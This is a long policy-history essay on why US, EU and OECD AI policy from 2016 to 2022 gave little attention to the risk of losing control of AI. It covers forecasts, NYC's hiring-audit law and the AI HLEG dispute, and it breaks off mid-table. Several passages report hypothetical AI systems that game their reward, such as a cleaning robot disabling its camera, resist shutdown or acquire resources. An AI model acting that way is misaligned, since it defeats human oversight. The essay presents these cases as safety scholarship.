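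The brief for Hall and Pesenti's *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* matters as much as the dates. Reviewers asked how to expand the industry would look for shortages of skills, data and investment whichever forecast they read. A forecast of large gains could strengthen their case with the Treasury, but ministers had framed AI as an economic opportunity before this forecast existed. Older forecasts, such as Analysis Group's 2016 study, could still have influenced ministers.

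American officials had also set aside long-term concerns about superintelligent AI in a White House report of October 2016. That year the president's office published another report, on automation and the economy, which PwC said gave no estimate of AI's total costs or benefits. The administration evidently did not need a trillion-dollar figure to treat AI as an economic subject.

More plausibly, the forecasts made an existing priority easier to defend. A finance ministry can compare £1 billion for AI research with £1 billion for roads if somebody has estimated the value of each. Nobody had made a comparable estimate for preventing a loss of control over AI, so an official seeking money for that would have had a weaker case. To separate this effect from the others, researchers would need drafts from before and after a forecast or a consultant arrived.

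### What later estimates changed

Economic results cannot easily prove the 2017 forecast right or wrong. If world output reaches $125 trillion in 2030, nobody can observe what it would have been without AI. PwC warned that other forces might hide or cancel the effect, and that the baseline already contained AI's past contribution. It also acknowledged that researchers had checked very few models of this type against historical experience.

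Later forecasts give some idea of how opinion has moved. For Britain, Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) estimated that broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools could raise labour productivity by about 0.3 percentage points a year and add around £400 billion to output over a decade. Accenture's newer figure is £736 billion by 2038 (Turner, *AI Could Add £736bn to UK GDP by 2038*). Both firms presented slow or uneven adoption as the main obstacle, and so, in Entman's terms, kept the same problem and remedy as the earlier forecasts.

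The UK government's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK* used the same type of model as the 2017 forecast and drew on 504 interviews with businesses. It included a pessimistic scenario, but that scenario was meant to capture uncertainty about how far companies would adopt the technologies.

PwC's own outlook changed more. In 2025 it forecast that AI could add up to 15 percentage points to world output by 2035, but warned that the gain could shrink to 8 per cent or even 1 per cent without enough trust and cooperation, according to The Exchange Asia's *Artificial Intelligence Could Boost Global GDP by Up to 15 Percentage Points*. The worst case in the 2018 tests was a gain of 9.8 per cent. Most of the forecast gain now depended on governance, which gives a finance ministry a reason to fund it. But PwC still published no scenario in which AI left the world poorer.

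## United States, 2016–2022

In 2016, American officials publicly discussed the risk of losing control of AI and explained why they considered it a low priority. Federal policies under two later presidents barely covered the subject. Because the officials wrote down their reasons, the United States is a better test of the framing explanation than countries where only a finished strategy is available.

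### The case for waiting

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council argued that general AI was decades away and that near-term policies should be much the same whether or not fears about it were justified. It therefore concluded that officials should work on the security, privacy and safety problems they could already see, fund some longer-term research, and watch for signs of change.

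The Council attributed its estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to a consensus of private-sector experts, but a footnote to the same sentence gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. Elsewhere the Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The letter introducing the report called such AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. The survey and the letter are hard to reconcile. If "very unlikely" means a 10 per cent chance by 2036, a researcher who accepted both estimates would have to believe that the probability would rise by at least 40 percentage points in the following four years.

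Officials had good reasons to distrust forecasts. One review of 95 predictions made since 1950 had found that most put general AI within 20 years, and another had found that technology forecasts of more than ten years were rarely more accurate than a coin toss. The Council treated this record as a warning against excitement, but it was also a reason not to be confident that a development was decades away.

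The claim about policies is stronger, at least for technical research. The Council quoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that might switch off its own camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Learning to prevent this would help today's customers and might also help the designers of much more capable systems.

The claim that the right policies were almost identical whether unusually capable AI systems were ten years or a century away is weaker for regulation. A rule requiring developers to tell the government before training such a system would have been valuable if the systems were ten years away, but a waste of effort if they were a century away. Officials in 2016 could reasonably have replied that nobody knew what to put in such a rule. That is a different argument, though, and it would have been a reason to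 start preparing one.

HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the report, criticized the report's assumption that long-term concerns were really long-term, but not its logic. The logic depended on that assumption, because near-term and long-term policies coincide only while advanced AI is distant. The government therefore needed a way to notice when advanced AI was no longer distant.

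The Council did propose one. Officials had asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching, and got three kinds of answer:

- A single system handles broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that does all the routine housecleaning a person can.
- One method replaces several that each suited a different kind of task.
- A system transfers what it has learned. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

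Large language models passed the translation and poetry test within seven years. By 2023, one chatbot could do all of those tasks, and the same basic method worked for computer code and images, but the housecleaning robot has proved harder to build.

The Council recommended that its AI subcommittee track milestones and report to senior officials, and that companies keep the government informed. President Obama expressed similar confidence in a magazine interview that MIRI quoted, saying that later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". But the recommendations included no instructions for what officials should do once a milestone had passed.

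### What safety researchers had asked for

The researchers who worried most about control mainly asked the White House for research money. Nick Bostrom proposed work on four topics: systems that resist interruption, supervision when human feedback is scarce, ways to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its objective, and ways to infer what people want from their behavior. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn the habits of computer security, where specialists spend much of their time trying to break their own systems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, warned that companies would face pressure to hand over control as systems became more effective, and also asked for more funding.

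Nate Soares, also of MIRI, answered the objection that fears of rogue AI depend on machines becoming sentient. He wrote that the concern was systems that pursue their programmed goals too well when those goals don't match what people intended. He also recommended against broad regulation, because experts disagreed so much about the future and AI could do much good.

Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made one of the firmest suggestions for a limit among the replies that MIRI excerpted. He was sceptical about superintelligence and reported that most AI researchers were too, but he thought the government should consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as financial trading, so that people could still supervise them.

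Members of the public also raised the subject. In response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one citizen asked whether officials had seen *The Terminator*, then described a machine that understands it can be turned off and does not want that to happen. This is close to Bostrom's interruption problem, but a busy official could easily have dismissed it as science fiction.

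Safety researchers had mixed reactions to the White House report. MIRI called it "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he argued that the report made weak recommendations on transparency because it underestimated AI's effects.

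The report's 23 recommendations show its priorities more clearly than its passage on superintelligence does. Two concern fairness in decisions about individuals. The National Science and Technology Council asked federal agencies to verify that their own systems were fair and effective, and to review the terms of grants that paid for such systems in states and cities. These requests specified who should act and how. Officials had also heard at a workshop that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that people could control it. The recommendation on control asked AI and safety professionals to develop their field together, but did not assign any agency a task.

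The recommendation on long-term research was to increase funding. It did not mention safety, although a companion research plan covered long-term safety. One recommendation addressed cyberattacks and another addressed autonomous weapons, but none addressed biological weapons.

### From leadership to rights

President Trump's administration changed the emphasis with a 2019 executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order required the Office of Management and Budget to advise agencies on regulating AI, which it did in a 2020 memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06). Under President Biden, the White House's science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. By then, New York City had passed Local Law 144, an early binding law on AI in hiring.

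| Document | Problem | Remedy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | The country might lose its lead in AI | Research budgets, government data, computing, standards, training and fewer barriers | Directs federal agencies; creates no right that anyone can enforce |
| M-21-06 (2020) | Needless regulation could slow AI, and public distrust could slow its adoption | Cost-benefit tests before new rules; waivers, pilots and voluntary standards | Guides agencies; places no duties on companies |
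| AI Bill of Rights blueprint (2022) | Automated systems can discriminate, invade privacy and make decisions people can't challenge | Five principles for designing and using them | None |
| Local Law 144 (2021) | Hiring tools may disadvantage people by sex, race or ethnicity | Yearly audits, published results and notice to candidates | Binds employers and employment agencies, with fines |

The 2019 order defined artificial intelligence, for its own purposes, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". That definition suits an order about budgets, but it leaves little room for asking what a system might do. The order referred to civil liberties and privacy partly as a condition for growth, since the White House wanted the public to trust AI so that the country could realise its full potential. Security in the order mostly meant keeping American technology away from rival nations and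 making systems harder to attack. The order gave several tasks to a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, but watching for milestones was not among them.

The budget office had 180 days, until August 2019, to issue its memo. It published a draft in January 2020 and the final version that November. Such a memo comes between a president's order and an agency's own rules. Friedler and Selbst (2025) note in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that people often overlook the importance of these intermediate instruments.

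In M-21-06, the Office of Management and Budget asked agencies to establish that a federal rule was necessary before regulating a company's use of AI. It also asked them to consider the rule's effect on innovation and to compare the risk from the AI system with the risk from whatever it replaced. Agencies were to estimate costs and benefits in money where they could, and describe them in words where they couldn't. The office told them to avoid anything that "needlessly" hampered AI, and not to hold AI to an impossibly high standard.

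This method works well for a tool that reads X-rays. A health regulator can compare how many tumours the tool and radiologists miss, and allow the tool if it misses fewer. The method works less well for a general-purpose model that might evade its developer's control, because there is no older system with a known failure rate. In such cases the memo asked agencies to evaluate the costs of not using AI as well. This made a rule on control harder to justify but did not forbid one, since an agency could still have described a catastrophic risk in words and judged it unacceptable.

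Jurisdiction was another obstacle. The memo asked each agency to consider risks from activities within its own authority. Road safety officials could look at driverless cars and health officials at medical software, but no agency was responsible for regulating general-purpose models. This gap would have existed even without the innovation-versus-rights framing.

The Blueprint reversed the order of priorities, putting rights before innovation. Its five principles called for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler helped write it, according to Friedler and Selbst. The White House stated that the document was non-binding and did not represent government policy. The safety principle partly resembled a general duty of care, since it called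 for testing before deployment and accepted that a system might need to be withdrawn. But the Blueprint applied to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, a description that would have been hard to apply to a dangerous model still inside its developer's laboratory.

### New York's hiring law and the impact ratio

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

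The audit centres on the impact ratio. An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its candidates whom the tool selects, and then divides it by the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a company, and its software selects 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 28 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

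Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The company in the example would have had to select 160 women to reach 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the company could publish its 0.70 and continue to use the software. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, and a rejected candidate's lawyer might use the published figure as evidence.

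The city also requires auditors to compare combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which can expose a pattern that simpler comparisons hide. Imagine a tool that assesses 100 people in each of four groups:

| Group | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 50 | 1.00 |
| White men | 30 | 0.60 |
| Black women | 30 | 0.60 |

Men and women each have a selection rate of 40 per cent overall, and so do Black and white candidates. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would report perfect ratios of 1.00.

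The ratio doesn't show why groups' results differ. A figure of 0.70 might come from biased training data, a requirement unrelated to the job, or a real difference in applicants' qualifications. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, since software that chose people at random from a large pool would score close to 1.00. The required audit leaves out age and disability, and auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. The audit also doesn't test what else the software can do, so a hiring assistant that leaked candidates' files or ignored its operator's instructions could still have excellent ratios.

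Few employers have published audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). The others had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, for instance as giving a tool's output more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the definition, and if they decide it doesn't, they have nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

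The New York State Comptroller also found weak enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates may never learn that software rejected them.

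When it wrote its hiring law, New York's city council could build on existing rules and practice. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal, and employers had been calculating selection rates for decades. The law fits well with Hagendorff's suggestion that drafters favour problems with a technical fix. No similar ratio existed for how reliably people can control an AI system.

### Set aside, mentioned or never raised

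Safety researchers raised the risk of loss of control in 2016. In the submissions that MIRI excerpted, they asked for studies rather than legal duties. The White House accepted part of that request but declined to let the risk guide policy.

The draft of M-21-06 gives clearer evidence of a deliberate exclusion. In January 2020 the Office of Management and Budget excluded "strong" or "general" AI from the memo's scope, calling such applications "more theoretical". The description covered AI that might be conscious, AI that matched people across many fields, and AI that could improve its own general abilities. It mentioned consciousness even though Soares had told the White House in 2016 that the danger did not depend on it.

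The final memo omits that sentence but still focuses on narrow AI, meaning systems for specialised tasks. The draft had warned of risks to privacy, individual rights, autonomy and civil liberties, and the final version added public health, safety and security. An appendix also warned that AI's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". For higher-risk systems, the Office of Management and Budget asked agencies to consider back-up systems and ways to limit what a failing system could do. Because agencies only had to "consider" these measures, the memo did not require them to make rules or require companies to run tests. Agencies did have to submit plans for following the memo by May 2021, but by late 2022 most of the agencies that this requirement probably covered had not published one.

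The 2019 order does not mention loss of control, and its public text does not show whether anyone proposed including it. The order also called for a plan, which officials could classify, to protect the country's advantage in AI, so they may have discussed misuse in documents that are still not public. The record for the Blueprint is similarly unclear. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held public meetings, but its formal request for information in 2021 was about biometric technologies such as facial recognition, so people who answered would naturally have written about surveillance and misidentification. Local Law 144 is the least informative case, because a bill about hiring tools gave people little reason to bring up runaway AI.

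Between 2019 and 2022 the main federal emphasis moved from American leadership to individual rights, and loss of control received little attention throughout, as we would expect if the framing shaped which risks officials addressed. But officials said general AI was distant or theoretical, which would have been a reason to give loss of control little attention under either emphasis. The Blueprint appeared about eight weeks before ChatGPT, and within a year of ChatGPT's release a new executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. This rapid change suggests that beliefs about the technology had been holding back federal action at least as much as the framing had.

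## The EU expert group on AI, 2018–2019

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy and investment. The group's draft guidelines of December 2018 included a section on long-term risks, such as an AI system that improves itself and departs from human values. In the final version of 8 April 2019, the group cut the section to a short paragraph and moved its examples into a footnote. Both the draft and the final text are public, as they are for the American budget office's memo, but here several people involved have also described the argument behind the change.

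The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the mathematician Olle Häggström both spoke about the risks of advanced AI at a European Parliament seminar in October 2017. Metzinger later joined the expert group.

### Fifty-two members and a consensus rule

*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, reports that 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobbying associations brought industry's share to 26 members, or half. By the article's count, ethics specialists held four seats, while consumer and civil rights groups held ten. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated the group. The software company SAP, for example, had links to three members: its own AI expert, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman,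 who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

The group's rules required members to seek consensus and vote only if they failed to reach it, so industry could not impose a text even with half the seats. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the procedure in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Any member could refuse to sign and publish a dissenting opinion instead, but neither Metzinger nor anyone else did. A consensus rule protects minorities, but it also gives a few determined people a good chance of removing a passage they dislike, especially when the group has only nine months to finish.

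Both sides of the innovation-versus-rights framing were present from the start. The Commission's AI strategy paired more investment with an ethical and legal framework, and the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) presented ethics as a way to win users' trust and so help European companies compete. Smuha adds that basing the document on fundamental rights was an important step towards common ground among such different members. The framing was therefore partly a means of reaching agreement. Even with this framing, the draft included long-term risks.

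### From a section to a footnote

The draft listed five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, citizen scoring, lethal autonomous weapons, and potential longer-term concerns. None of the five covered biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Members had not agreed on the list and asked the public for comments. They singled out the longer-term concerns as "highly controversial".

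That part of the draft gave three examples, each with an explanatory footnote:

- Artificial consciousness might create systems that suffer and that people would have to treat as having rights.
- Artificial moral agents, which would form their own moral judgements and act on them, might make it harder to keep humans responsible.
- Self-improving general AI would design a more powerful successor, which might design another. The draft warned that human values might not survive this process even if the first system's designers had built them in carefully.

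Only the third example clearly describes loss of control. A system that people control could still suffer, so solving the control problem would not address the first example.

| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Chapter on rights and principles | Closing list of opportunities and concerns |
| Examples | Three in the main text, with explanations | One footnote, which also named superintelligence, without explanations |
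| Assessment | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| Response | Invest in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Assess the topics regularly |
| Disagreement | A notice that members had not agreed | The footnote added that many people consider the examples unrealistic |

Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had disappeared except for the footnote. This overstates the cut, since the final Guidelines kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns. But that paragraph did not explain how a self-improving system might lose its original goals, and its call for regular assessment was easy to forget because no institution was assigned to do it.

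Smuha recalls that most members accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks. They argued about whether those risks included general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the Guidelines. The consultation, which closed on 1 February 2019, drew more than 500 comments from outside the group, according to the European Commission. Smuha gives long-term risks as the clearest example of a subject on which those comments contradicted each other.

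Klöver and Fanta report, without naming a source, that Virginia Dignum, who works on AI ethics, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Smuha doesn't mention a threat, but she writes that opinions on general AI often did not divide by stakeholder group, which fits a quarrel among academics better than a campaign by companies. Losing Dignum and Floridi would have embarrassed the group, because the draft had taken its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose main paper had Floridi as lead author and Dignum as a co-author.

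### Whether superintelligence was worth discussing

In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, "Should We Be Afraid of AI?", Floridi accepted that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but found them utterly implausible, because nobody knew how to begin building one and scientists understood little about human intelligence. He also thought that worrying about them distracted people from real problems. People were still debating this long after the group had finished its work.

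In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* (2019), his reply to the Guidelines' critics, Luciano Floridi argued that societies should plan AI carefully, with a long-term strategy, instead of learning by trial and error. The paper does not discuss superintelligence, but its argument would seem to favour studying self-improving systems as well, unless they are so implausible that planning for them wastes effort. His case therefore depends heavily on how plausible such systems are.

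Peter Bentley, a computer scientist who had spoken at the same parliamentary seminar as Metzinger, was more emphatic, calling it irrational even to imagine that superhuman AI would emerge. He argued, among other things, that developers would have to test an advanced system on every likely variation of its problem. With 100 input variables that can each take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check, so he expected testing to prevent rapid progress.

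Häggström, who was not a member of the group, answered Bentley on his blog in March 2018. He pointed out that every engineering project relies on partial testing, and that nobody checked every possible input to Microsoft Word. (Partial testing is also a reason for concern, since a system that passes may still fail in a case nobody tried.) He noted that surveys found AI experts sharply divided about the risk. He also questioned whether building AI gave people special insight into its future, since nobody assumes that farmers are best at predicting the future of agriculture.

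In his own case, Häggström drew on the distinction between final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which help it achieve its final goals. Suppose a very capable system has the final goal of winning as many chess games as possible. It can't win if somebody switches it off, and more computers would help it play better, so it has reasons to resist shutdown and acquire computers even though nobody asked it to. Nate Soares had described the same danger to the White House in 2016.

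Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but maintained that policymakers shouldn't ignore them. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, which grew out of his 2017 lecture, he endorsed the principle that expensive precautions against improbable risks can be worthwhile if the potential harm is great enough. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. A government that would spend heavily to prevent 10,000 certain deaths also has a reason to spend money on reducing that risk.

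The probability is the weak point, as it would have been in the economic forecasts. The draft itself stated that nobody could calculate one for the rarest events. Metzinger thought it unethical to run incalculable risks of this size and proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Someone who rejected that ban could still accept the draft's more modest request for research to narrow the uncertainty.

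The two sides disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI was realistic, as American officials and safety researchers had in 2016. This is evidence against the innovation-versus-rights framing being the main cause of the cut. The draft may have contributed by putting conscious machines under the same heading as machines that escape control, so a member who found the first absurd had to accept or reject both together. The draft also began its discussion by observing that all current AI was limited to particular domains. General-purpose chatbots made that observation out of date within about four years.

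Elsewhere, the draft described a related technical problem in plainer language. Under its human oversight requirement, developers were to ensure that systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". Nick Bostrom had raised a very similar problem with the White House in 2016. The draft did not label this part controversial, and members may have found loss of control easier to accept as an engineering problem than as a forecast about superintelligence.

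### The fight over red lines

The group also argued over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

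These correspond closely to the draft's first four critical concerns. Self-improving AI was not among the red lines that Klöver and Fanta reported, so the people who opposed red lines were not necessarily trying to remove the long-term section. Metzinger and Pachl said the pressure against red lines came from industry. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. But not everyone from industry opposed red lines, since Bergmann had helped write the list.

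The published texts don't show when the phrase was dropped. The December chapter on these subjects already lacked it, which suggests that part of the dispute happened before the public saw a draft. The same chapter was inconsistent about scoring. Its passage on citizens' rights said governments should never systematically score people, but its passage on critical concerns called for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out when scoring was confined to one area of life.

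The passages that Smuha quotes from the final document describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and say that developers should not proceed with a system in its existing form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger's complaint that the document contained no non-negotiable principles is therefore too strong. But under voluntary guidelines, the company that wants to sell a product is usually the one that decides whether it violates dignity. A red line against citizen scoring would have settled that question in advance for scoring systems.

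In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the group returned to the critical concerns and called for exploring binding rules on them. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did include outright bans.

### Ethics washing and the answers to it

Metzinger published *Ethics washing made in Europe* on the day the Guidelines appeared. He used "ethics washing" to describe companies organising and encouraging ethical debates to delay or prevent binding law. The longer the debate lasts, he argued, the longer a company can keep its business model unchanged. He accused governments of something similar when they set up ethics commissions instead of regulating.

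He also called the phrase "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" in extracts reprinted as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company can do more harm if its AI is reliable. He still thought the Guidelines were the best in the world on their subject.

Some of the events fit his charge. In November 2018, the group suspended its work on recommendations for legislation because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta concluded that this gave companies more time before any binding rules. But an overambitious timetable, which members criticised, could also have caused the delay.

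Smuha answered that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law, so critics were wrong to blame the group for the voluntary format. Many EU laws already applied to AI. After the consultation, a small legal task force separated legal duties from ethical ones, and the final Guidelines made "lawful" a distinct condition of trustworthy AI. They also applied trustworthiness to the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself, which partly answered Metzinger's conceptual objection.

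Floridi argued that ethics could shape new laws, guide people where no law existed, and set standards higher than the law's. He thought regulation would sometimes come too early or stifle valuable innovation. With more than 70 sets of AI principles in circulation, companies could choose whichever set best justified what they already did. He saw the Guidelines as a common standard that would make this harder.

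In June 2019, the group asked the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Less than two years later, the Commission proposed a binding law. This is the best evidence against the strongest version of Metzinger's charge, because the Guidelines evidently didn't prevent legislation. They may have delayed it, but showing that would require evidence that the Commission was ready to legislate sooner.

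Much of what is known about the group's discussions comes from people who lost its internal arguments. Metzinger and Pachl supplied most of the criticism in Klöver and Fanta's article. Häggström had worked with Metzinger on late passages that the group didn't use, and shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Smuha's account is a useful check because she coordinated the work and defended the result. She confirms the long argument over general AI but not the threats to leave, and she does not describe industry's part in removing the red lines.

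### Seven requirements and the 2020 White Paper

The draft had ten requirements for trustworthy AI. The final Guidelines merged most of them and added one on society and the environment, leaving seven. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document with options for a future law. It repeated the seven requirements and noted that existing laws in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. It proposed legal duties for high-risk uses, and several of these duties closely resembled the group's requirements.

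| Final requirement (2019) | Draft requirements it absorbed | Closest duty proposed in the White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Robustness and accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; data governance | Standards for training data |
| Transparency | Transparency | Information about a system's abilities and limits |
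| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Representative training data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | None |
| Accountability | Accountability | Record-keeping |

Two of the seven requirements could have covered parts of the control problem. The robustness and safety requirement included a fallback plan for system failures, and the White Paper's examples of human oversight included a stop button in a driverless car. But a stop button helps only if the system doesn't interfere with it, and the part of the draft that gave readers a reason to think a system might interfere, the explanation of self-improving AI, had been deleted.

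The group had little say in how the Commission used its work. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020), Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the group and published it before receiving the group's final results. They called the few ethicists among the 52 members "a fig leaf". But they welcomed the White Paper's proposal to check high-risk systems before sale and its attention to mental health risks.

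Metzinger and Coeckelbergh objected mainly to how the Commission defined high risk. Under the White Paper's general test, an AI system was high-risk only if companies used it in a high-risk sector, such as health care or transport, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. The two warned that successful applications move from one sector to another and that risks change over time. The problem is greater for a general-purpose model, because its developer may finish training it before anyone has decided which sectors will use it.

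## The OECD AI Principles and their spread

On 22 May 2019, about six weeks after the EU's expert group published its Guidelines, the OECD's Council adopted the Recommendation on AI, which contains the OECD AI Principles. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments, and parts of its wording later appeared in other governments' documents. Several countries might therefore have left out loss of control and catastrophic misuse because they worked from the same few texts, not because each had judged those risks minor.

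### Who wrote the Principles

The OECD lists 55 members of the 2018–2019 expert group behind the Recommendation. National delegations and the European Commission supplied 33, the OECD's business advisory body four, trade unions two and civil society two. Most of the others were invited experts. Wonki Min, South Korea's vice-minister for science, chaired the group.

Industry had a much smaller share of the seats than in the EU's expert group, where it held half, but it may still have had considerable influence. USCIB, an American business association, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the Recommendation, though such an association has reason to tell its members so.

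The invited experts included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Both companies were openly trying to build general AI, so the control problem was a familiar subject there. None of the experts came from the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute, which had all sent researchers' views to the White House in 2016. The OECD's published history of the group's four meetings gives little beyond dates and places, so it is unclear whether anyone raised loss of control.

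### Five principles and four named risks

The five values-based principles apply mainly to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who build, deploy or operate AI systems.

| Principle (2019) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Using AI to benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality |
| Human-centred values and fairness | The rule of law, human rights, privacy and non-discrimination, with safeguards such as a capacity for human determination |
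| Transparency and explainability | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and helping those it harms to challenge the outcome |
| Robustness, security and safety | Systems that work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions; record-keeping and risk management |
| Accountability | Responsibility for a system's proper functioning |

In five further recommendations, the OECD advises governments to invest in research, support a digital ecosystem, create an enabling policy environment, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. The preamble includes both sides of the innovation-versus-rights framing, referring to human rights and privacy and also to preserving "economic incentives to innovate". The OECD linked the two through trustworthiness, which it hoped to make an advantage in the global market.

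The risk management clause lists "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" as risks. The 2019 text never describes loss of control or mass harm, although "safety" is broad enough to include a system that resists shutdown, and the same principle mentions foreseeable misuse. The text is more specific about rights, calling for people harmed by an AI system to get plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision, whereas the safety principle only rules out "unreasonable" risk.

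The OECD also defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". This doesn't exclude the danger that Nate Soares described to the White House, since a system can pursue a human-defined goal too well. It is a poorer fit for language models, which can pick up tendencies in training that nobody specified. In November 2023 the OECD changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives".

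### Eighteen days to the G20

Trade and digital economy ministers from the G20 group of large economies met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 9 June 2019, eighteen days after the OECD's Council met. In an annex to their statement, the G20 (2019) reproduced the OECD's principles almost word for word and acknowledged the source. The ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles, which cover what developers should do, but only "takes note" of the recommendations to governments, which is a weaker endorsement.

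The G20 includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, none of which belongs to the OECD. Such different governments probably accepted a text that promotes human rights and democratic values so quickly because it was general and not binding. The ministers' own list of challenges was also close to the OECD's: changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and a shortage of AI skills. The list left out biological weapons, which trade and digital ministers would not normally handle, so the choice of meeting may explain the omission as well as the choice of template does.

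By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation: the OECD's 38 members and eight others, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. The OECD (2024) reported to its Council that Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye had drawn on the Principles in their AI strategies, and that Britain and Israel had done so in principles for regulators.

### Four ways a policy can spread

The G20 case is unusually easy to explain because the ministers credited their source. Researchers usually have to infer how a policy spread from indirect evidence. Political scientists distinguish four mechanisms, which correspond to the learning, rivalry, imitation and pressure in Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's definition of policy diffusion.

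| Mechanism | How it works | What an observer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Officials study how a policy worked elsewhere | They cite results, copy successes and drop failures |
| Competition | Officials fear losing trade or investment to a rival | The rule changes soon after a rival's, and officials cite costs or market access |
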